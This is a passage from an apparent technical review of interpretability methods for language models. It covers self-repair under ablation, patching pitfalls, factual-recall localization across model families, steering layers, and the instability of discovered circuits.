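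"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" found two reasons why removing an attention layer can understate how much that layer contributes to the answer. A later attention layer often contributed more after the removal, as when layer 20 compensated for layer 18 in the paper's main example. Late MLPs that normally lower the top answer's logit also lowered it less. When a middle layer was removed, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

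If a later layer takes over when a layer is removed, the removed layer was performing the function in the intact model, and ablation understates its role. But if late MLPs normally cancel part of the layer's contribution, the model depends on that layer less than its direct effect suggests.

Such canceling seems to be common in normal runs too. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what each layer adds to the residual stream across about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, each layer's contribution tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine of about −0.2. If the two contributions are equally long, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. The pattern was absent in GPT-2, the model used in much of the work on ablation methods.

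Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, then measured self-repair for single heads on ordinary text:

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair has been found in several model families, but it was incomplete and very uneven. For one head, it could be close to zero on some tokens and larger than the original effect on others, where removing the head improved the prediction.

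Uneven repair can change how heads rank. If later components repair 80% of a head's direct effect of 1.0, removing it shows an effect of only 0.2, so it looks weaker than a head with a direct effect of 0.4 and no repair. Heimersheim and Nanda are fairly unconcerned about the problem because even 30% of a large effect is usually visible. That helps researchers determine whether a head matters, but it is less helpful for identifying the top five heads.

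Some self-repair comes from no component at all. Before computing logits, the model divides the residual stream by a factor *S* proportional to its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number *S*′ and everything left in the stream counts for more. For a head in the last layer of a model whose attention and MLP run in parallel, this is the only possible source of repair:

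change in logit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × original logit + (*S*/*S*′) × change in direct effect

If the original logit is 15, the ratio is 1.02 and the head's direct effect is 0.5, the logit changes by 15 × 0.02 − 0.5 × 1.02 = 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair overall.

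The type of ablation affects this too. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, the ratio was above 1 on 91% of tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another head, zero ablation could raise the correct logit even when the head had been helping, so researchers who used only zero ablation might conclude that such a head was harmful.

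### Zeroing the wrong numbers

Even a simple zero ablation can remove the wrong numbers. Each of the 12 heads in a layer of GPT-2 small produces 64 numbers. The model joins them into a vector of 768 and multiplies it by an output matrix, which mixes the heads' outputs before the result enters the residual stream. To remove one head, a researcher has to zero its 64 numbers before the multiplication. Zeroing 64 numbers afterwards removes part of the combined output of all 12 heads.

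Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found the second version in existing code and compared it with the correct one. The test was a copying task in which the model sees four words, then the first three again, and has to supply the fourth. Across all 144 heads, the effects under the two versions had a correlation of 0.057, and the two top-five lists had no heads in common. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative, the correlation was 0.001, and the top-five lists again had no overlap. The error is easy to overlook because both versions produce a complete ranking of heads. It is one of the few causes of disagreement here that is simply a bug, and it can be found by reading the code.

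### Floors and ceilings

Huang's study also shows how accuracy can hide an effect. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying examples right and 0% of a set of simple additions. No ablation can lower a score of 0%, and when accuracy is near 100%, a head can matter a good deal without changing any answers. Removing one of the five most important heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.41 nats on average, from a baseline of −0.83. This is roughly a fall in probability from 0.44 to 0.29, at which the word can still be the model's first choice.

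Probability also can't fall below zero, which can hide heads that work against the original answer. After Zhang and Nanda swapped the name in the indirect object task, that answer had an average probability of 0.03, so a head could lower it by at most 0.03. Their threshold for detecting a negative head was a drop of 0.027. One of the two negative name movers lowered the probability by 0.022, so it went undetected. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability started at 0.0005 and neither negative head was detectable. Measuring the logit difference, which has no lower limit, revealed both heads.

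The choice of measure can also change which token position shows the largest effect. For factual recall in GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda divided the total effect of restoring MLPs at the subject's last token by the total effect at its middle tokens.

| Corruption | Ratio with probability | Ratio with logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

Depending on these two choices, the subject's last token matters either more than four times as much as its middle tokens or somewhat less than they do. A single heat map is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that models look up facts at the last token, although the claim has other support, such as the fact that ROME edits work better there.

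### Comparing with other heads

Any ranking of heads has a top five, so researchers need to know how large an effect heads chosen without regard to the task would have. Huang picked the five heads with the largest effects on half of the copying examples and tested them on the other half. The controls were 1,000 random sets of five heads and 1,000 sets drawn from the same layers as the chosen heads.

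| Heads removed, one at a time | Average drop in log-probability (nats) |
|---|---|
| The five chosen heads | 0.412 |
| Random heads | 0.029 |
| Other heads from the same layers | 0.051 |

None of the random or layer-matched sets did as much damage as the chosen five heads, so the five heads' effect on copying is real. It is less clear whether they are specific to copying. Huang subtracted their effect on addition from their effect on copying, which left 0.139 nats, compared with 0.011 for random heads (*p* = 0.078). In a preplanned rerun with 500 examples per task instead of 200, the difference fell to 0.056 (*p* = 0.274). The same test was positive in DistilGPT2 (*p* = 0.001), so the heads may be more specialized in that model.

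The positions of the five heads also suggest that they play a general role in GPT-2 small. Three are in the first layer, which can't contain induction heads, and may do early processing that many tasks need. However, addition is a weak comparison task because the model can't do it, and a change in the log-probability of an answer it never gives is hard to interpret. Huang also used only zero ablation, so some of the damage could come from the unusual activations that zeroing creates.

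### Patching a direction inside a component

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) describes another problem, which arises when researchers patch a single direction instead of a whole output. It is closely related to the parasite features described earlier, but here the direction that affects the model's output is normally inactive.

Take a model with three internal numbers that has to output its input *x*, which is either −1 or +1. The first number equals *x* and feeds the output. The second also equals *x*, but nothing uses it. The third is always 0, although it has a connection to the output:

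output = first number + 2 × third number

On the input −1, the three numbers are (−1, −1, 0), and on +1 they are (1, 1, 0). Suppose a researcher takes the −1 run and replaces only the component along the diagonal between the second and third numbers with its value from the +1 run. This adds 1 to both, giving (−1, 0, 1). The output, which is the first number plus twice the third, becomes −1 + 2 = +1, the same as in the +1 run, even though neither of the patched numbers affects the output in normal runs. If she instead replaces the second and third numbers completely, she gets (−1, 1, 0) and the output stays at −1.

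Makelov and colleagues found a direction like this in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, inside an MLP layer that isn't part of the known circuit. Patching that direction changed the model's answers in the expected way, but patching the layer's full activation did not. They also knew which direction in the residual stream carries the signal for whether the repeated name comes first or second. Among all the heads and MLPs, only the S-inhibition heads normally wrote different values along this residual stream direction for the two word orders. The patch made the MLP write along it too, through a pathway that is dormant on this task.

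In a 2024 reply, Wu and colleagues argued that the definition of an illusion was too broad because it would also cover some intuitive and desirable explanations. They attributed the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. Much of this dispute is about what a successful patch is supposed to show. The patch proves that researchers can control the answer from this MLP, but the evidence is against the claim that the model normally uses this MLP to produce the answer. Patching the whole component and checking what it writes in normal runs are easy ways to distinguish control from normal use, though patching the whole component could also show no effect because opposing effects cancel.

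### Testing circuits and SAE features

Researchers also use ablation to score a finished circuit's faithfulness. They ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the behavior remains. In 2024, Miller and colleagues reported that these scores are highly sensitive to seemingly minor details of the ablation. They concluded that a score reflects the researchers' methods as well as the circuit, because the ablation determines what task the circuit has to perform.

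In the indirect object task, whether a circuit looks faithful can depend on which averages replace the outputs of the heads outside it. Suppose those heads carry the information that the next word is a name. Averages over prompts from the task preserve that information, because every prompt calls for a name, so the circuit only has to choose between "John" and "Mary". Averages over ordinary text remove it, and the same circuit may predict "the". Judged by the probability of "Mary", the circuit would look faithful in the first test and unfaithful in the second. The logit difference between the two names would show much less of this change, because it ignores "the". A faithfulness percentage is therefore hard to interpret unless the report includes the ablation method and the metric.

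Ablating SAE features can involve a hidden choice of token. A feature is active at many tokens, and researchers usually measure the effect of ablating it where it is most active. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, points out that this token depends on the SAE, so two SAEs may be compared at different places in the text. Noël trained six SAEs from the same starting point, changing one training choice in each, so that a given feature should mean much the same in all of them. In any two of these SAEs, only 13.9% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 11.3% in Gemma 3 1B were most active at the same token. This is well above chance (3.5% in Gemma 2) but far too low for a fair comparison. Agreement was lower with more text, because there were more tokens where a feature could be most active. Google's released SAEs for Gemma 2 have the same problem, with 30% to 48% of matched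 features most active at the same token in both SAEs of a pair.

When Noël measured each SAE at its own preferred tokens, 7.6% of the variance in effects in Gemma 2 and 11.9% in Gemma 3 appeared to come from differences between SAEs on particular features. Measuring the SAEs at shared tokens reduced these figures to about zero and 2.4%. Choosing the shared tokens differently gave 6.3% for Gemma 3, so the correction is less complete for that model. The shared-token comparison also covers only features that were active at a common token in all six SAEs, which were 55% of those tested in Gemma 2 and 35% in Gemma 3.

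The disagreement that Noël removed was modest to begin with. More importantly, 67.4% of the variance came from measuring the same feature at different tokens. A single measurement of a feature's causal effect may therefore be a poor predictor of its effect elsewhere in the text.

Adjusting for the size of the intervention can reverse a result. Noël compared the rarest features of a trained SAE with equally rare ones from a partly random SAE. The trained features had about 0.7 times the raw effect of the others, but 1.7 times the effect per unit of change to the activations.

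### When the choice makes little difference

Some changes of method leave the answer almost unchanged. Besides patching activations, Sun and colleagues copied the weights of single components from an instruction-tuned model into its base version. They scored the components on two measures, how far an activation in a middle layer moved toward a direction associated with the instruction and how closely the output probabilities matched the tuned model's. In Llama 3.1 8B, on the task of writing in capitals, the top 20 heads and top 200 neurons were nearly the same under both measures.

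Changing the intervention affected the results much more than changing the measure. Patching activations identified mostly heads and neurons in the middle layers, while patching weights identified neurons in early layers, with little overlap between the two lists. Sun and colleagues interpret the early neurons as the source of the instruction signal and the middle heads as collecting and routing it, which would make both lists correct.

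The measures agreed in one model on one task, and that agreement probably depends on how the researchers chose the direction. They selected it because adding it to the base model restored the behavior, so it was already closely tied to the output. Internal measures without that link can be misleading. In *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026), patching each of three components shifted an internal readout by nearly the same amount (1.63 to 1.83), but the effects on the model's preference between answers differed by a factor of 7.4.

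Fast approximations can also agree well with full experiments. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each component without rerunning the model for each one. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026), it shared 95% of its top 20 heads and 91% of its top 150 with full patching in Llama 3.1 70B. The rank correlation across all heads was only 0.60, so the approximation is safer for finding the strongest heads than for ordering the rest. Sun and colleagues' similar shortcut for weights was less reliable. It recovered about two-thirds of the top 20 heads, and its overlap on the top 1,000 neurons fell from 80% in a 3-billion-parameter model to 49% in a 13-billion-parameter one.

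## Model families and model size

Papers sometimes place the same behavior in different parts of a network because they studied different models. Yin and Steinhardt used one method on 12 models and found that induction heads matter less for few-shot learning in the larger ones, so a difference in method can't be the reason. But most conflicting papers also differ in their prompts, interventions and measures. Factual recall in Alibaba's Qwen models is a useful test case because two teams applied similar methods to the same family and came to different conclusions.

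### Factual recall in 17 models

The original causal tracing studies used GPT models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, extended the method to 17 models: five GPT models, three Llama models, five Qwen2.5 models, and four that DeepSeek made by further training Qwen and Llama models. For each model they took 100 CounterFact facts that it recalled correctly, and they ran three tests at the last token of the subject:

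- Restoration: use causal tracing, restoring the output of attention or the MLP at one layer of the noisy run.
- Severing: restore the residual stream but hold attention or the MLP to its noisy output, and measure how much of the recovery disappears.
- Knockout: without any noise, set the outputs of attention or the MLPs to zero in five consecutive layers, and count how many of the model's 50 likeliest tokens relate to the subject.

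Restoration pointed to early MLPs in the GPT and Llama models and to early attention in the Qwen models. Choe and colleagues concluded that Qwen models recall facts mainly through attention. Severing gave very different results. The table shows how much of the effect disappeared when they severed the layers where it was most concentrated.

| Model | Attention severed | MLP severed |
|---|---|---|
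| GPT-2 XL | 31.32% | 69.52% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.82% | 89.40% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8.25% | 83.55% |
| DeepSeek's version of Qwen 1.5B | −0.14% | 83.60% |

On this test, Qwen looks much like Llama, and GPT-2 XL relies on attention more than the other models do. A team that ran only the severing test would have reported that MLPs dominate in all four models.

Choe and colleagues argue that severing an attention layer underestimates its importance because information can take other routes around it. Also, if the test restores the stream only at the subject's last token, as in the original tracing work, the subject's other tokens stay noisy. Attention would then gather mostly noise from them anyway, so holding it to its noisy output changes little. But both problems apply to every model, so neither explains why severing attention had a much larger effect on GPT-2 XL than on Qwen.

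Knockout also pointed to attention, since zeroing early attention layers in the Qwen models substantially reduced subject-related tokens. Choe and colleagues consider knockout more reliable than severing, but the two tests differ in three ways. Knockout uses zeros instead of noisy values, covers five layers, and counts related words instead of measuring the probability of the answer. For the Space Needle, "tower" could count as much as "Seattle". The claim about Qwen therefore depends on trusting restoration and knockout over severing, and the team looked for a flaw in severing only after severing and restoration gave conflicting results.

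### Exceptions within families

The family labels also fit the results imperfectly. Restoring early attention had a marked effect in GPT-2 Large but not in the small and medium versions. In Llama 3.2 3B, restoration showed no clear role for attention, but knockout placed recall mainly in early attention. Knockout gave inconsistent results in DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen. In their fuller analysis of the Qwen family, Choe and colleagues describe attention and MLPs as contributing jointly, a weaker claim than the one in their abstract.

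Size doesn't explain these exceptions. Meng and colleagues had suggested that models with few layers might store facts in early attention, but Choe and colleagues saw no clear attention effect in GPT-2 small, which has only 12 layers. They also couldn't find an architectural feature that separates Qwen from the rest. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B have MLPs of similar width (14,336 and 13,824), and both let several attention heads share keys and values, yet only the Qwen model is an exception. The number of heads, the tokenizer and the vocabulary size didn't explain the difference either.

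The models that DeepSeek retrained from Qwen mostly resembled Qwen, and the one it retrained from Llama resembled Llama, so the pattern seems to come from the original pretraining and to survive later training. Eight of the 17 models therefore share one lineage and shouldn't count as eight independent confirmations.

### A different answer for Qwen

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied whether masked diffusion models recall facts in the same place as ordinary language models. Masked diffusion models generate text by filling in masked tokens in several steps, instead of always predicting the next one. Park and Jo traced facts in four main models, including Qwen2.5 7B, and found a primary site in the early-to-middle MLPs at the subject's last token in all four. Qwen also had a secondary early attention site.

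Both teams therefore found something distinctive about early attention in Qwen. They disagree about whether it matters more than the MLPs.

| | Choe and colleagues | Park and Jo |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen models | Qwen2.5 from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct |
| Facts | 100 per model, from CounterFact | At least 676, from a separate set of 1,209 |
| Noise | 3 standard deviations of the subject's token vectors | The same |
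| What they restored | Attention or MLP output at one layer | Attention or MLP outputs in ten adjacent layers |
| Score | Rise in the probability of the answer | Share of the lost probability recovered |
| Main site in Qwen | Early attention | Early MLPs |

The level of noise was the same, so it can't explain the conflict, but the number of layers restored at once might. In a hypothetical case, restoring attention raises the probability by 0.10 at one layer and does nothing elsewhere, while restoring the MLP raises it by 0.03 at each of eight neighboring layers. When layers are restored one at a time, attention has the larger effect, 0.10 compared with 0.03. With a window of ten layers, the MLPs have the larger effect, 0.24 compared with 0.10, if their effects add up. These numbers are invented, but Choe and colleagues did find that the attention effect in Qwen was highly concentrated in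 one early layer.

The scores could also rank attention and MLPs differently. Take two invented facts:

| | Probability lost to noise | Recovered by attention | Recovered by MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact A | 0.80 | 0.40 (50%) | 0.20 (25%) |
| Fact B | 0.10 | 0.01 (10%) | 0.08 (80%) |
| Average | | 0.205 (30%) | 0.14 (52.5%) |

Attention has the larger average rise, but the MLP recovers the larger average share, because averaging shares gives Fact B as much weight as Fact A. This would matter in practice only if the model relied more on attention for facts it recalls confidently than for other facts. Park and Jo found that the effect peaked at the same token and depth at every level of confidence, but they don't report whether the balance between attention and MLPs also stayed the same.

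Park and Jo also zeroed MLP outputs as a check, but only in the diffusion models. One of these, Dream, started from Qwen2.5's weights and has the same secondary attention site, which is further evidence that the site comes from pretraining. Zeroing its MLPs hurt recall most in roughly the layers that tracing had identified. They didn't run a matching test on attention, so this result can't show whether MLPs or attention matter more.

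The dispute has practical consequences because Choe and colleagues advise people who edit facts in Qwen to target attention more than MLPs. Park and Jo, however, edited only MLPs in Qwen, and all 500 edits in their test set produced the new answer on the original prompt. A successful edit is poor evidence of where a fact was stored, but it shows that an engineer can change the answer without targeting attention.

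A third study suggests that early attention isn't special to Qwen. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) used gradients to estimate the effect of each layer's attention and MLP for 100 correctly answered questions per model. In every language model they tested, both early attention and early MLPs were active at the tokens that name the subject. Their scores ignore whether an effect helps or hurts the answer and cover all the subject's tokens instead of just the last, so they don't show which module dominates.

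Venhoff and colleagues also found that where a model appears to recall facts can depend on whether it receives the subject as text or as an image. They compared language models with LLaVA models, which add image input to an existing language model. When LLaVA models had to identify the subject from a picture, the early site disappeared, leaving only the later one at the end of the prompt. Probes suggested that these models identified the subject too late for the early MLPs to look up facts about it. Copying early MLP outputs from the original language model, which was given the subject's name, recovered an average of 35% of the lost accuracy, compared with 16% when the outputs were copied to random positions.

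### What would decide it

An experiment to settle this would give Qwen and Llama models of similar size the same factual questions, chosen so that every model answers them correctly and with similar confidence. It would measure the difference between the logits of the right answer and a fixed wrong one, while restoring and removing attention and MLPs in single layers and in windows of layers. If attention still mattered more in Qwen than in Llama under all these settings, the difference would come from the models themselves. If the ranking changed with the window, the two teams would have measured different things.

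Park and Jo show why matching confidence is important. Tracing peaks were lower in the diffusion models than in the ordinary models they were paired with, but the diffusion models also assigned lower probabilities to their answers, and confident answers tend to give higher peaks. When the researchers compared facts with nearly equal starting probabilities, the peak in LLaDA, a diffusion model, was still only 18% to 57% as high as the peak in Llama, so confidence can't fully explain the difference.

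The experiment should also test whether early attention prepares information about the subject that the MLPs then use to look up the fact. If so, both teams would be partly right, and the benefit of restoring early attention should mostly disappear when the later MLPs are held to their noisy outputs. The preparation can't just be joining the pieces of a long name, because early attention still stood out in Qwen when Choe and colleagues repeated the restoration test with single-token subjects.

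Even a clear difference between model families wouldn't show what caused it. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, includes a comparison of six model families on two tasks using the same circuit-finding algorithm. This removes differences in method, but the comparison includes only one model from each family, and the models range from 124 million to 2.8 billion parameters, so family, size and training data all vary together. Finding the cause would require training models that differ in only one respect.

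### Where steering works best

Steering also works best at different depths in different models. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) looked for the best layer for each of seven behaviors, including refusal, hallucination and sycophancy, in four chat models. Raj computed difference-in-means directions from answers that show the behavior and answers that don't, added and subtracted each direction at every layer, then tried more strengths in the nine layers around the best one. Raj chose the layer by how far steering could shift the model's preference between two answers both ways. Relative depth here is the layer's number, counting from zero, divided by the last layer's number.

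| Model | Layers in total | Best layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 11–13 | 0.35–0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 12–16 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 13–15 | 0.42–0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 17–19 | 0.63–0.70 |

The best layer varies much less between behaviors within a model than between Qwen and the other three models. For refusal, it was layer 13 in both Llama models and in Mistral. In Qwen it was layer 18, although the same relative depth would be layer 11. A researcher who copied the layer setting from Llama could wrongly conclude that Qwen barely represents refusal.

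Since one method produced all of these results, the gap is better evidence of a difference between models than two separate papers would be. But the layer scan has a weakness. It used the same steering coefficients at every layer, although the same coefficient can be a large change at one layer and a small one at another:

relative strength = |coefficient| × length of the steering direction / typical length of the residual stream

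A layer can therefore look best partly because the same coefficient has a stronger effect there. Raj held relative strength constant in another experiment, which measured how steering one behavior affects the others. The effects peaked at a relative depth of about 0.42, but this figure averages all four models, so it can't show whether Qwen peaks later. The study also included only one Qwen model, whose result may not hold for the whole family.

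In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three steering methods on a much larger set of up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Two of the methods were function vectors and task vectors, which serve the same purpose, but task vectors copy the residual stream at one layer instead of adding up the outputs of selected heads. The table shows how often each came close to the model's accuracy with five demonstrations, across all combinations of model and task.

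| Method | Reached at least half of five-shot accuracy | Reached at least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 20% |
| Function vectors, best settings | 76% | 52% |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69% | 35% |

The best layer varied widely with the model and the task, and some models didn't respond at any layer. But much of the apparent difference between models came from the settings. Tuning the number of heads and the strength of the vector raised the share of near-complete successes from 20% to 52%. Before concluding that a model lacks a mechanism, researchers should check whether they reused settings tuned for another model. The figures for the best settings are biased upward because they are the highest scores from a large search.

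Some differences between models remained after tuning. Ten heads were enough for a function vector in GPT-J, but in Mistral 7B the vector for naming capitals had little effect until it included 128 of the model's 1,024 heads, and it kept improving up to 512. The same ability may therefore be concentrated in a few heads in one model and spread over hundreds in another.

The third method, DoLa, compares a model's predictions at an early layer with its final predictions to favor factual answers. It raised the original Llama 7B's score on one measure of truthfulness from 0.26 to 0.32 but did little for most other models. In these models, the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers tended to rise sharply at the same late layer, so the early layers added little to the comparison.

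Like Choe and colleagues, Da Silva and colleagues looked for architectural causes and found no clear pattern. They acknowledge that the models also differ in training data and optimization, and that they lacked the resources for controlled experiments.

### Differences between copies of one model

Two models from different families will differ somewhat even if the family has no effect, because training starts from random weights. To judge whether a difference between families is large, researchers need to know how much a model changes when retrained from a new random start. *Position* (2026), which argues for more research on training, points out that most circuit studies use a single model. Few researchers can therefore make this judgment. *Position* also cites work by Rivière and Trott in which the layers containing the most important heads for telling word senses apart varied with the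 random start.

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, measured this variation directly. They trained 26 configurations of small GPT-style models, most of them 50 times and the 12-layer ones five times. They then matched each attention head in one copy with the head in the same layer of another copy that had the most similar attention pattern. In one eight-layer configuration, the average similarity was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth. Middle layers were generally the least stable, and deeper models varied more. This complicates interpretability work, since many localization claims concern the middle layers.

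When Bali and colleagues searched all layers for the best match, most heads still matched one at a similar depth, although heads in the middle layers often matched one in a neighboring layer. The residual stream was more stable than the heads. Two copies of a model may therefore carry similar information at similar depths but distribute the computation differently across heads. However, heads with matching attention patterns could still write different information to the residual stream, because the patterns show only which tokens a head attends to.

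### What can carry over from one model to another

Head numbers are comparable only between models that share a starting point, such as a base model and its fine-tuned version. If a circuit in one model consists of heads 1 and 2 in layer 4, there is little reason to expect the same head numbers in a separately trained model. A layer adds up its heads' outputs, so swapping two heads along with their weights doesn't change the model's behavior. A layer with 12 heads has 12! = 479,001,600 equivalent orderings, and the random initialization determines which one a model ends up with. Layer numbers, however, are meaningful because each layer builds on the ones before it.

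*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five ways that mechanisms in two models could correspond. The table shows how each applies to induction heads, which Trott considers one of the best candidates for a general mechanism.

| Correspondence | Question | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Do the parts do the same job? | Yes, in models of many sizes |
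| Developmental | Do they form at a similar point in training? | Yes |
| Positional | Are they at a similar absolute or relative depth? | Roughly, in relative depth |
| Relational | Do they connect to other parts in the same way? | Yes, they rely on heads that attend to the previous token |
| Configurational | Do they occupy a similar region of weight space? | Not known |

Trott treats functional correspondence as the minimum for calling two circuits the same, and other kinds of correspondence as further evidence that they are. This distinction helps state disputes more precisely. Raj's directions have the same function in Llama and Qwen but different positions. In the dispute over factual recall, both teams agree on the function, the token and the approximate depth, but disagree about which type of component contributes most.

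To try out the scheme, Trott studied heads that attend to the previous token in four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine random starts each. Each head's score was its average attention from each token to the one before. These heads emerged at about the same time in all the models, after around 1,000 training steps (about 2 billion tokens), though slightly earlier and more strongly in larger ones. Their positions were less consistent. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 or 4, depending on the random start.

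The timing may be less universal than it looks, because all the Pythia models learned from the same data, and Trott measured only a few checkpoints after step 1,000. Also, the scores measure attention, so they don't establish that the heads do the same job.

One objection to generalizing from old models is that it may soon be unnecessary, because automated tools could find the circuits in each new one. Trott replies that researchers would still need a way to describe how those circuits are alike. In the blog post *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott imagines a paper that reports two "noun phrase heads" in layer 4 of the smallest Pythia model. Readers could reasonably look for heads with the same function at a similar depth in another model, but they would have no reason to expect the same head numbers, even in a retrained copy of that model.

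## Circuits that change with the data or the settings

Researchers often identify a different set of components as the circuit in the same network when they draw a new sample of prompts, reword the prompts or change one setting in their software. Some of this variation is sampling noise, but some would remain with unlimited data because a network can contain several circuits that pass the same tests.

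### How scores become a circuit

Most automated methods for finding circuits score edges, the connections through which a later component reads what an earlier one added to the residual stream. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. For each prompt, the methods patch one edge at a time with its value on a corrupted prompt and score the edge by its indirect effect, which is how far the chosen measure falls. They then average each edge's scores over a dataset and keep the edges with the largest averages, either those above a cutoff or a fixed number such as the top 20. Finally, they remove any edges that no longer connect to anything.

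A tiny difference in scores can change the circuit by moving an edge across the cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is 0.050 and an edge's true average score is 0.051, with a standard deviation across prompts of about 0.026. Averaged over 100 prompts, the score has a standard error of about 0.0026, so the edge falls below the cutoff in roughly a third of samples. With 10,000 prompts, it almost never would. These numbers are invented, but the standard deviation is realistic.

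### Resampling the prompts

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how much circuits vary. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B on three standard tasks: indirect object identification, subject-verb agreement, and "greater-than", in which the model completes a year so that it is later than one in the prompt.

They first computed exact scores, but had enough compute to do this only for GPT-2 small on two of the tasks. The standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was often close to half its mean. Most studies use faster gradient-based estimates, and with one of these the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

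Next, they tested whole circuits with the bootstrap, a standard way to estimate sampling error. They made 100 resamples by drawing prompts from the original dataset at random with replacement, so some prompts appeared several times in a resample and others not at all. They found a circuit in each resample and compared every pair using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number of different edges they contain between them. The average was 0.561. For comparison, two 20-edge circuits that share 14 edges have an index of 14/26, or about 0.54.

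The table shows the average overlap for each model and task. The figure in brackets is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differed from the full model's.

| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.67 (11%) | 0.39 (66%) | 0.34 (69%) |
| Verb agreement | 1.00 (8%) | 0.66 (80%) | 0.69 (75%) |
| Greater-than | not given | 0.42 (21%) | 0.33 (21%) |

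The perfect score for GPT-2 is trivial, because its circuit for verb agreement has only one edge under most settings. Without that score, the average falls to 0.50. Four of the Llama circuits disagreed with the model on at least two-thirds of prompts. They hardly explain the behavior, so we can learn little about good circuits from their instability. The greater-than results are more worrying, because those circuits matched the model on 79% of prompts and still had overlaps of only 0.42 and 0.33.

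Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap resamples. Two 20-edge circuits would have to share about 18 edges to reach that overlap. In their own results, only the one-edge circuit would pass, which shows that a high overlap isn't enough to make a circuit informative.

Circuits were more stable across newly generated datasets (0.790) and paraphrased prompts (0.799). Oddly, new datasets changed the circuits less than resampling an old one did. On indirect object identification, the error of the circuits in the base Llama model also fell from 66% to 15% with new datasets, which resampling alone can hardly explain. The original and new datasets probably differ in some other way, such as size or difficulty, so the resampling score of 0.561 may not be typical of sampling error.

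### Changing the settings

Changing the method had larger effects on some tasks. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations of gradient estimate, averaging rule and type of patching, and compared each circuit with the median one. On greater-than, the lowest overlap was 0.086, between circuits of 10 and 28 edges that shared three. On indirect object identification, it was 0.071, or one shared edge out of 14. Part of the low overlap comes from differences in circuit size, since a 10-edge circuit can have an overlap of at most 0.36 with a 28-edge one. Verb agreement was much less sensitive, with no overlap below 0.53.

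Méloux and colleagues also found 330 circuits for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small while varying everything at once. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, so the search was far from random. They report that seven edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits, but their list has only four above 80% and seven above 70%. They acknowledge that their measure, the Jaccard index, may miss a stable "functional core" because it counts a vital edge and a marginal one equally.

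A circuit's stable core could still be uninformative about the task. Three of the four most common edges connect an MLP to another MLP or to the output. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that circuits made of whole components were fairly consistent across examples, but consisted largely of the same MLPs whatever the task. Removing one task's circuit damaged an unrelated task about as much as removing that task's own circuit. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to a task but inconsistent across examples.

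Méloux and colleagues studied simple tasks and a single family of gradient-based methods. They argue that other methods would face similar problems, since any method that averages scores and applies a cutoff can amplify small differences. This is plausible, but the effect could be much larger or smaller with other methods.

### What better estimates can fix

If an edge crosses the cutoff because of sampling noise, a larger dataset should help. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), which finds circuits in image models, reports that the overlap between repeated runs rises steadily with the number of examples. Another option is to leave borderline components undecided. *Certified Circuits* (2026) repeats the search with different parts of the dataset deleted and includes a component only if it appears often enough. The resulting circuits, also in image models, were very stable across random seeds.

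Better scores help too. The standard gradient method, EAP-IG, moves the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in small steps. At each step it calculates the slope, meaning how fast the measure changes with an edge's activation. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, changed how these numbers combine:

EAP-IG score = total change in the activation × average slope

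new score = sum over all steps of (change in the activation × slope at that step)

Suppose an activation stays at 0 for the first half of the path and rises by 1 in the second half, while the slope is 4 in the first half and 0 in the second. The edge never affects the output, because the activation changes only when the slope is zero. EAP-IG multiplies the total change by the average slope, which gives the edge a score of 1 × 2 = 2. The new method multiplies the change by the slope within each half and adds the results, which gives 0 × 4 + 1 × 0 = 0. In tests on four models and three tasks, the new method's circuits overlapped between samples at least as much as EAP-IG's did.

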